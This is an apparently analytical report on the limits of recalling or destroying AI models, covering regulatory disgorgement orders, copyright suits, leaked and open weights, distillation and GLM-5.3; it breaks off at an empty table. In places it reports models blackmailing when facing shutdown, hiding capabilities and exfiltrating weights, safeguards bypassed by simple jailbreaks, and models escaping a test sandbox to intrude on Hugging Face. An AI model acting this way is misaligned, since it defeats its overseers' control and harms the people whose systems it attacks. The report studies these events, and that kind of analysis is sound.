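In 2022 the FTC extended the remedy to children's data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had marketed a weight management app to children as young as eight and collected their health information without the parental consent that US law requires. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies this as the first use of the remedy under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The companies paid $1.5 million, according to the US Department of Justice, which brought the case for the FTC. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that they also had 90 days to destroy every model built wholly or partly on the children's information and swear that they had done so.

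The terms were similar to Everalbum's, but this time a federal court entered the order, which included a cash penalty. In 2023, settlements with Amazon's Ring camera business and an education technology company also required the companies to delete algorithms, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*.

The case against the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid changed the remedy more. The FTC's main complaint was that the chain had used face recognition unfairly in its shops, so the remedy now covered harmful use of a system as well as dishonest collection of data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes this widening of scope across the field, as other enforcers and litigants take up the idea.

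Rite Aid agreed to the terms in December 2023 and a judge approved them the following February. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans face recognition in the chain's shops for five years. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and videos from its system and all models derived from them. It then had to deal with copies that it had passed to others. Within 60 days it had to:

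- identify every third party, except government bodies, that had received the photos, videos or derived models;
- send each one the complaint and the order, and tell it to delete the material;
- demand written confirmation, and forward any replies to the FTC within ten days.

This is close to a carmaker's recall, since Rite Aid presumably knew whom it had dealt with. But Rite Aid only had to instruct the recipients and demand an answer, not make them comply, and a recipient that ignored the letter would not clearly have broken the order. The exception for government bodies also meant that the instruction did not have to go to any police force that had received the images.

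### Why deletion works here, and what nobody can check

In each of these cases the FTC knew who owned the model, and the owner had an address and officers, as well as a business to lose. The public had never downloaded the weights. Lying would have meant perjury for whoever signed the statement and further penalties for the company, probably to keep a model it could replace. All three companies had also agreed to the terms. A company that had spent over $100 million on one model, as OpenAI reportedly did on GPT-4, would have much more reason to fight the order in court, and perhaps to cheat.

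A sworn statement is still weak evidence that no copy exists. Engineers routinely make backups, and Lance Elliot, an AI specialist whom Pastis quotes, says that a company can easily reinstate a deleted model because other copies probably exist. The FTC's best chance of discovering a copy is probably an employee who discloses it.

Even an honest company may not know which derivative models the order covers. Its staff have to work out which later models began as copies of the tainted model or learned from the same data. Bari points out that companies sometimes cannot tell which part of a dataset was collected illegally, since data passes through many hands before it reaches them.

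Partners may also hold copies of a model. Everalbum had marketed its technology to outside customers, but the deletion clause did not require it to contact them. If any had received the model as software, their copy could have remained after the original was deleted. Rite Aid's order addressed this gap, at least in its wording.

The FTC has since become less insistent on deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, without telling the users. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, on 30 March 2026. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that the settlement requires neither payment nor the deletion of data. On the day of the settlement Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said that all options were still open but that a remedy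 "needs to actually solve the problem".

Clarifai says it deleted the material anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Clarifai was not a party to the settlement, so it apparently was not bound by an agreed definition of a derived model or subject to 20 years of monitoring. It did not say how long the models had been in use, and outsiders would not know if it had licensed one to a customer or built another from it.

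### Copyright owners who ask for destruction

Authors and publishers have asked courts for the same result on a much larger scale, but they did not get it in the main American suit to reach a settlement. A group of authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed uses, but he refused to excuse Anthropic's library of books from pirate websites (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

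One class member, Hale, objected that the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement should also require Anthropic to delete its AI models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this and several other requests in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026), because they "go beyond the scope of this Settlement and the remedies attainable thereunder". Anthropic must instead destroy the pirated books within 30 days of final judgment and certify in writing that it has done so, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

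The company also told the court that it had not used any part of the two pirated collections to train its commercially released language models. If that is true, even a rule as broad as Everalbum's would not have required deleting those models. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released, and the authors must again rely on the owner's word.

The New York Times's *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in June, still seeks an order to destroy "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works". It relies on a section of the Copyright Act that lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of things that can reproduce them. The newspaper alleges that the models have memorised its articles, and that Microsoft's computers store the models and the training data. Its argument is strongest if the court accepts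 that a model contains copies of what it memorised.

A British court rejected a similar idea in November 2025 in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* reports the judge's view that an infringing copy must at some point have contained or stored the copyright work, and that this model never had. The ruling does not bind American courts, and a language model that reproduces articles word for word may be harder to defend.

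As of early November 2026, the New York court had not ruled on fair use. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers in the litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works and that the US government has filed a brief supporting fair use. If OpenAI wins on fair use, the claim that models should be destroyed for having trained on the articles will probably fail too. A federal appeals court decision may help the publishers somewhat. The court held in September that the start-up ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on another company's case summaries. However, it noted that the tool could not generate new text and said this distinguished it from generative AI.

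OpenAI and Microsoft could technically destroy models that only they hold, but an order could not recall OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss if that model turned out to incorporate the newspaper's work. The court would also need reliable information about what went into each model, and would depend heavily on the defendant's own records for it. The New York Times (2026), itself a plaintiff, reported that in July the publishers accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its training data for their articles, and asked for sanctions.

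### Retired models, and promises to keep them

Companies usually retire hosted models without being ordered to, because a better model has arrived, the old one is expensive to run, or it has become a legal or reputational risk. Vale.Rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* objects that nobody outside OpenAI can now use the model that launched ChatGPT in 2022. Researchers cannot run new tests on it, compare it with later models or check what people said about it at the time. The essay also argues that retirement reduces accountability because it removes the evidence of a model's faults.

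A company that retires a model withdraws it from use but may keep the weights. OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought GPT-4o back soon afterwards when users protested. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a retired model has been stored or deleted, and the FTC has a similar difficulty confirming that a model it ordered destroyed is gone.

In 2024, Johnson and Obradovich suggested that developers keep retired models available by running them on request and charging users for the cost. The Vale.Rocks essay discusses their proposals and argues that companies would probably not agree. It favors publishing the weights instead, but says companies have little incentive to help competitors.

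In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep old models running for customers, which would cost far more.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, sets out Anthropic's four reasons for preserving model weights in *On model weight preservation*. Some users value particular models, and researchers need old ones for comparison. In simulated tests, models that expected to be shut down sometimes resorted to blackmail, and a promise of preservation might make that less likely. Finally, if AI systems can have interests, retiring one might wrong it. Häggström grants that together these reasons make a considerable case, but he rejects the third because he thinks a developer who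 needs a policy to avoid provoking an AI should not have built that AI.

Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic might need to delete a model in an emergency. People often discover what a model can do only months after its release, and he thinks tests before release are unreliable, partly because a capable model might hide its abilities. If Anthropic found that a released model was extremely dangerous, for instance because it could design biological weapons, it would have to shut the model down quickly. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. Häggström argues that Anthropic ought to break its promise to keep the weights in that situation, and that if the situation is plausible, it should not have made the promise.

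The conclusion seems too strong, because Anthropic could keep the promise for ordinary models and make an exception for dangerous ones. As a compromise, a reader's comment on his essay suggests holding the dangerous weights offline in a high-security facility, letting safety researchers study them there for a limited time, and then deleting them. Under either arrangement, the company would decide when a model had become too dangerous to keep. A court could still overrule the company. If the judge had granted Hale's request in July, Anthropic would have had to delete models it had promised to preserve.

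## LLaMA and WizardLM-2: weights that got out and could not be called back

A court can order a company to destroy a model only if the company still controls the copies. Meta lost control of LLaMA in March 2023, when the weights leaked, and Microsoft lost control of WizardLM-2 in April 2024, when its researchers published it before testing it properly. Both models are long out of date, and developers deliberately publish far stronger ones.

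### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would license the models for noncommercial use only and approve researchers case by case, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

Meta gave the people it approved the model files themselves. On Friday 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through a variety of torrents. Torrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central website to shut down. Somebody asked Meta on its GitHub page to add the torrent link. Meta did not deny the leak. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, its spokesperson defended the release strategy and told reporters that some people had "tried to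 circumvent the approval process".

For about a week, the files were of little use without expensive chips. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook that stores each parameter in about 4 bits, shrinking the smallest model to 4 gigabytes. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running that model on a laptop the same night. The next morning he ran the 13-billion-parameter version, which Meta had rated above OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests. By 13 March other people had the smallest model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi hobbyist computer and on a phone.

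Also on 13 March, a Stanford University group published *Alpaca*, a model derived from LLaMA (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them for three hours, using rented chips that cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had helped make the model, but it suggested that anyone with the leaked weights could cheaply turn them into something like a commercial assistant.

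The Stanford group soon closed its public demonstration of Alpaca, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. AI Business' *That Was Fast* reported that the group took down only the demonstration. Alpaca's training data and recipe remained public.

### What Meta's takedown notices reached

Meta used copyright law to pursue the copies. In the staff notice *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face's osanseviero told users that Meta had asked the company to remove a LLaMA page, and invited both sides to explain themselves in public. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about one project, llama-dl, and said that most of its forks (copies in other users' accounts) infringed Meta's rights to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects.

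One letter therefore had a large effect on GitHub, which tracks which projects are copies of others, but none on the torrents or on files people had already saved to their own disks.

The legal basis for the notice was also open to dispute. The developer behind llama-dl, who posts as shawwn, said he had downloaded the weights from Facebook. His planned reply to the notice, posted on GitHub, was that nobody can hold copyright in a neural network trained on public data. If he was right about copyright, Meta could have relied only on its licence, which binds the people who accepted it and probably not someone who downloaded the weights from a torrent.

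Meta could have kept the ability to end access to LLaMA by letting researchers use it only on Meta's servers. In a letter that June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta whether it had considered doing so (U.S. Senate, 2023). Anthropic could end access to Mythos, and did so for the telecommunications company that US officials distrusted. But researchers who use a model on somebody else's servers usually cannot examine or alter its weights, and Meta released LLaMA partly to let them do that.

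Meta soon dropped this kind of restriction. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2, which almost anyone could download after accepting a licence and most businesses could use commercially. Recalling every copy of the first LLaMA would therefore have kept a model of that quality from the public for about four and a half months.

In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models with a system that used some of LLaMA's technology, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. Its founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data. If so, 01.AI used LLaMA's design but did not need the leaked weights.

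### WizardLM-2

Microsoft researchers based in Beijing released WizardLM-2 deliberately. They announced it on 15 April 2024 as a family of three models and put two of them on Hugging Face for anyone to download. They made the largest by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and rated the result only slightly below a version of GPT-4.

Microsoft took the weights down within hours. In an apology on Hugging Face, the WizardLM team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new procedure, and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which measures how readily a model produces insults, threats and similar material. The team promised to finish the test quickly and publish the model again. An employee familiar with the rules said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, according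 to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, whose article *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded and re-uploaded the model.

One of them, a user called alpindale, put a copy of the largest model on Hugging Face on 16 April. It was still there in July 2026, when Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Featherless, a commercial inference provider, also offers the model (*WizardLM-2 8x22B*, 2024). The researchers who made it have since left Microsoft for the Chinese company Tencent, according to *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*.

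Microsoft was in a weaker legal position than Meta because its researchers had released the two models under Apache 2.0, a licence that irrevocably allows anyone to copy, alter and redistribute the work. Unless Microsoft could show that its staff had no authority to grant the licence, it probably had no grounds for sending notices like Meta's.

The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* describes Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic, and many people mirroring it. OctoAI, an inference provider, had started offering WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it online.

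### Whether a recall would have prevented harm

OctoAI arranged for another company, Vijil, to run the kind of toxicity test that the researchers had missed. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 overall, and the Mixtral model it was built on scored 89.46. Higher scores mean less toxic output. On 1,000 prompts meant to provoke insults, WizardLM-2 passed 96.5% of the time and Mixtral 75.6%. WizardLM-2 did worse only on a set of 50 adversarial prompts. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result, but the gap is wide. Mixtral stayed public throughout, so a successful recall of WizardLM-2 would have left people with a more toxic alternative. The test did not measure other dangers, such as help with fraud.

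The evidence about LLaMA is thinner. Three months after the leak, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley feared that criminals would use the model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They noted that it would write a message posing as somebody's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The misuse they could cite was mild. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and the Alpaca demonstration had given wrong and troubling answers. They also acknowledged that people had misused ChatGPT, a hosted model, for malware and phishing.

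Few cases of harm are known, but there may be more, because nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own computers or tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it. Still, it is hard to identify any serious harm that recalling LLaMA would have prevented, especially after Meta released Llama 2.

The evidence of harm is much stronger for image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which its publisher withdrew in 2024. Altered open-weight models of this kind have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

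### An update that OpenAI could undo

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show what a company gives up by publishing weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model but could not undo its release. The comparison does not depend on gpt-oss-120b having a similar fault.

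For this reason, Casper and colleagues concentrate on what developers can do before they publish. A developer can offer partial access first and watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which may last longer than safeguards added later. Such filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological weapons and related subjects, but one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective.

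### How a hosted model can escape its owner

A developer can withdraw a hosted model only while nobody else has the weights. Of the ways weights can get out, a leak like LLaMA's, in which somebody passes on files the owner shared, is the easiest to prevent, because the owner can refuse to share them.

Theft is harder to rule out. A hosted model's weights must be on the machines that answer users, often in several cloud companies' data centres, and some engineers need access to them. Owners can encrypt stored files, restrict who may read them and limit how much data can leave the machines. Limits on outgoing data protect large models best, since a thief would have to move terabytes unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft, but this is only mildly reassuring, since a government that stole weights would probably keep quiet about it.

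Distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights. The Stanford group used it on a small scale to make Alpaca. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Hash matching cannot detect a model made this way, because no file was copied. If OpenAI deleted o1, the Chinese model would be unaffected.

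On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and that this was the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They also said that Chinese officials probably knew of it.

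They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, Moonshot must have collected the data during the roughly 18 days when the public could use Fable 5 before Kimi K3 came out, unless it had access some other way. That seems a short time to shape such a large model, although developers can add such data late in training.

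Some of the dates in the advisory also look wrong. NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, long after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error is a reason to be cautious about the details.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as baseless. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide and accused Washington of double standards because American developers distil Chinese models too, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.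 The dispute is also about how companies get those answers. In June Anthropic had accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

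The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. These measures can limit what a rival collects in future, but a model's owner cannot take back answers it has already given. Withdrawing a hosted model has the same limit, so it would hurt a developer that depends on distillation mainly by cutting off new answers to learn from. The Shanghai researchers had themselves warned of this dependence, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was counting on it when he said of Chinese companies that "they can never get ahead of us", as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports.

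## GLM-5.3: the practical limits on copying, hosting and running a large model

The smallest LLaMA ran on a laptop a week after the leak, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are about a hundred times larger. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in China), has about 753 billion parameters. Anyone may download it, but few people own a machine that can run it. Copying, hosting and running a model this large have very different costs, which largely determine who can still hinder someone who wants to use it.

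Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, not only the organisations Anthropic had chosen for Mythos.

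During those two weeks Z.ai could still have cancelled the release. That would have kept back GLM-5.3's later training, which accounts for all of its improvement over GLM-5.2, but not the base model the two share, because GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June.

### Downloading and hosting

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gives the exact size of the shared base model as 753,329,940,480 parameters. Z.ai's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, confirms the rounded figure and shows that the company stores most of the parameters in a one-byte format, so the file is about 753 GB. It fits on a one-terabyte drive and takes a little under 17 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

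Hosting the file takes far more bandwidth. A gigabit connection running nonstop could deliver about 14 copies a day. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in a month. If each had fetched the whole file, the site would have sent out about 309 million GB. The real amount was surely much smaller, because automatic programs inflate such counts, but it was still more than a hobbyist could supply. Popular models of this size depend on a few companies that can afford to distribute them for free.

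That dependence slows copying but does not stop it, because copies circulate on peer-to-peer networks that no hub controls. People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

### What it takes to run the model

A model runs quickly only if all of it fits in fast memory, usually the memory on GPUs. A common data-centre GPU has 80 GB. The number of GPUs needed depends on how many bytes store each parameter, and people often shrink models by rounding the parameters. The rounded copies, called quantized versions, are usually a little less accurate.

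| Model and storage format | File size | Download at 100 megabits a second | 80 GB GPUs needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, two bytes per parameter | 1,507 GB | 33 hours | 19 |
| GLM-5.3, one byte | 753 GB | 17 hours | 10 |
| GLM-5.3, half a byte | 377 GB | 8 hours | 5 |
| A 9-billion-parameter model, half a byte | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes | 1, or an ordinary laptop |

These are minimum figures, because the computer also needs working memory for the text it is handling. APXML's *GLM-5.3*, an online hardware calculator, estimates this at 29 GB for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, and recommends sixteen GPUs with 141 GB each. That recommendation is probably higher than most people need, because it assumes two bytes per parameter, twice what Z.ai's own file mostly uses. Even so, Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, notes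 that running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power.

The 9-billion-parameter model is much harder to withdraw, because everyone who downloaded it can keep using it offline and without relying on any company. If every hub removed GLM-5.3, most people with a copy would still need someone else's machines to run it.

### Ways around the hardware requirement

Quantized versions are the easiest to find. Hugging Face listed 37 of them for GLM-5.3, most presumably made by people outside Z.ai. Quantized versions have become a large part of how people use open models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the site's download records and found a new group of intermediaries who shrink and repackage other developers' models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, one such community account had the largest share of downloads of any developer,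 at 16.4%.

Some people use slower memory instead. GLM-5.3 has a "mixture of experts" design, in which the computer uses only part of the model for each token. Z.ai has said that GLM-5, an earlier model in the family, uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters at a time. If GLM-5.3 is similar, a computer running the half-byte version reads about 20 GB for every token it writes. Ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper per gigabyte than a GPU's, might deliver 100 GB a second. A well-equipped workstation could then write about five tokens a second, roughly as fast as a person reads.

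Five tokens a second is fast enough for conversation but poor for long automated jobs, including cyberattacks. In its own tests, Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 writes 115 tokens a second on commercial hardware, and gave it up to six hours for each hacking task. At five tokens a second, a task that used the full six hours would take nearly six days.

Users can avoid buying the hardware by renting it. Cloud companies rent out machines with eight or more GPUs by the hour, and the customer loads the weights. Inference providers run the model themselves, so their users need no more hardware than a user of Claude does. Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the model at $1.40 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) of input and $4.40 per million tokens of output.

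With both kinds of renting, the user again depends on a company that has billing records and can close an account or refuse to host a model. Someone who runs the model on a slow workstation needs nobody's permission but has to wait longer for its output.

Better training may also reduce the hardware requirement over time. On 18 August the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 the same score for general ability as Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 had come out a month earlier and is nearly four times as large. A rule that relied on Kimi K3's size to keep most people from running a model that capable would have lost much of its effect within weeks.

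### What Anthropic found

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits without human help, an ability Anthropic first announced in Claude Mythos Preview in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

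*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on a test built from flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 had managed none. The researchers also gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws. It combined them into an exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

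Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants mandatory testing of open models, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But two other sources support its main finding. The US government's CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai itself reported that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected.

Anthropic's comparison could mislead because, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was close to what Anthropic had in April but clearly behind the best closed models available in August. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5. But on a separate set of 869 exploitation tasks, it solved 130 within six hours, while the best closed model tested solved 293.

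The two companies also describe the safeguards differently. Fasano and colleagues say that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai says it added several layers, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Both accounts may be accurate, because a screening system protects only the service that runs it. Z.ai therefore cannot add a classifier that covers every user of GLM-5.3, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 after the June jailbreak.

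### Hugging Face's handling of altered models

Hugging Face could do more than Z.ai about the copies on its own site, but its record is mixed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. That is a small share of the roughly 3 million models on the site, but the count includes only models whose makers labelled them.

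Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It does not clearly forbid removing a model's safeguards, which people also do for other reasons. In early October, the site took down a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. It left up another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, although users had to accept conditions to download it. Models from other developers that were also marketed for attacks stayed up. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

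If a site decided removals by model name, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a blander name. Judging a model by its abilities would be fairer but expensive, since the site would have to run each derivative, which takes five or more GPUs for GLM-5.3. Hash matching would not help much with derivatives.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and offering the finished result to everybody. The argument for taking down models is strongest for these ready-made derivatives, because removing them from the largest hub hinders unskilled users the most. A developer who makes tools for removing safeguards replied that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

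Security work is a better reason for keeping some of these models available. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) says that commercial AI companies regularly refuse to help with authorised attacks on a client's own systems, even under contract, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work.

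In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company needed to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intrusion, but commercial American models refused because the records contained real attack code. The company used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Stan does not say that anyone had removed that copy's safeguards, so the episode is better evidence for the usefulness of open weights than for the usefulness of altering them.

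### Who could still refuse

Most possible users of GLM-5.3 would depend on a hub, cloud company or inference provider to get or run it. The market for hubs is the most concentrated of the three. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work for Hugging Face, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and call it the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models.

Downloads on Hugging Face are much less concentrated among a few developers than they used to be. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of them. In the year to August 2025, the most popular model, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8%. Chinese developers have since become more important. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in August 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the previous year's downloads, Stan reports. Longpre and colleagues had put China at 17.1% a year earlier,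 but they counted models from unaffiliated users separately and filtered out automatic downloads, so the numbers are not directly comparable. An American rule aimed at developers would miss a large share of downloads, but one aimed at Hugging Face would cover models from any country.

In 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and said that more than 18 million people use the site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain an open platform. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* reports that the payments company Stripe had agreed a month earlier to buy OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many open-weight models, for $7.5 billion.

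These purchases give governments larger, better-known companies to deal with, and Nvidia already has to follow US export rules for its chips. But Nvidia earns money when people run models on their own hardware, so it has little commercial reason to restrict downloads. It could also lobby against a rule restricting them far more effectively than Hugging Face could alone.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, proposes that the European Union use this concentration. Instead of banning open models, the EU would put legal duties on Hugging Face and GitHub, which CEPS calls the chokepoint that the file passes through. CEPS does not specify what the duties should be.

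Hubs could check users' identities before releasing the most dangerous weights, in line with the suggestion by Özcan and colleagues to limit some models to verified users with approved purposes. A check would leave a record and turn away casual users. It could also let security teams download a model that the hub would otherwise refuse to host. But one person with access could still make the weights public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. The check would work best if hubs applied it from the first day, and it would do almost nothing for GLM-5.3, which people had been downloading freely for months.

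In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that developers of open models lose control of the weights after release, so they should set stricter limits beforehand than developers of closed models. It also argues that the largest models are mainly at risk of misuse by well-resourced attackers, because running and altering them takes so much computing power and skill.

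The hardware figures above support that only in part. Altering a 753-billion-parameter model is expensive, but Tse and colleagues themselves point out that one person can do it and distribute the result to many others. If an inference provider hosted the altered version, its customers wouldn't need the hardware to run it. The compute barrier therefore depends partly on providers refusing to run such models, and some providers operate in countries where American or European orders have no force.

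Mishcon de Reya goes further, arguing that computing power is the only thing governments can realistically control because chips, unlike software, are scarce and physically traceable. This is more convincing for training models than for running them. Training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips, but GLM-5.3 fits on five to ten, too few for governments to find reliably through export controls.

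Such controls already appear to affect training. In November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases after the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia.

### How far open models trail closed ones

When a government withdraws a closed model, the benefit lasts until someone publishes an open model that can do the same things. Estimates of how long that takes vary with what people measure.

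| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
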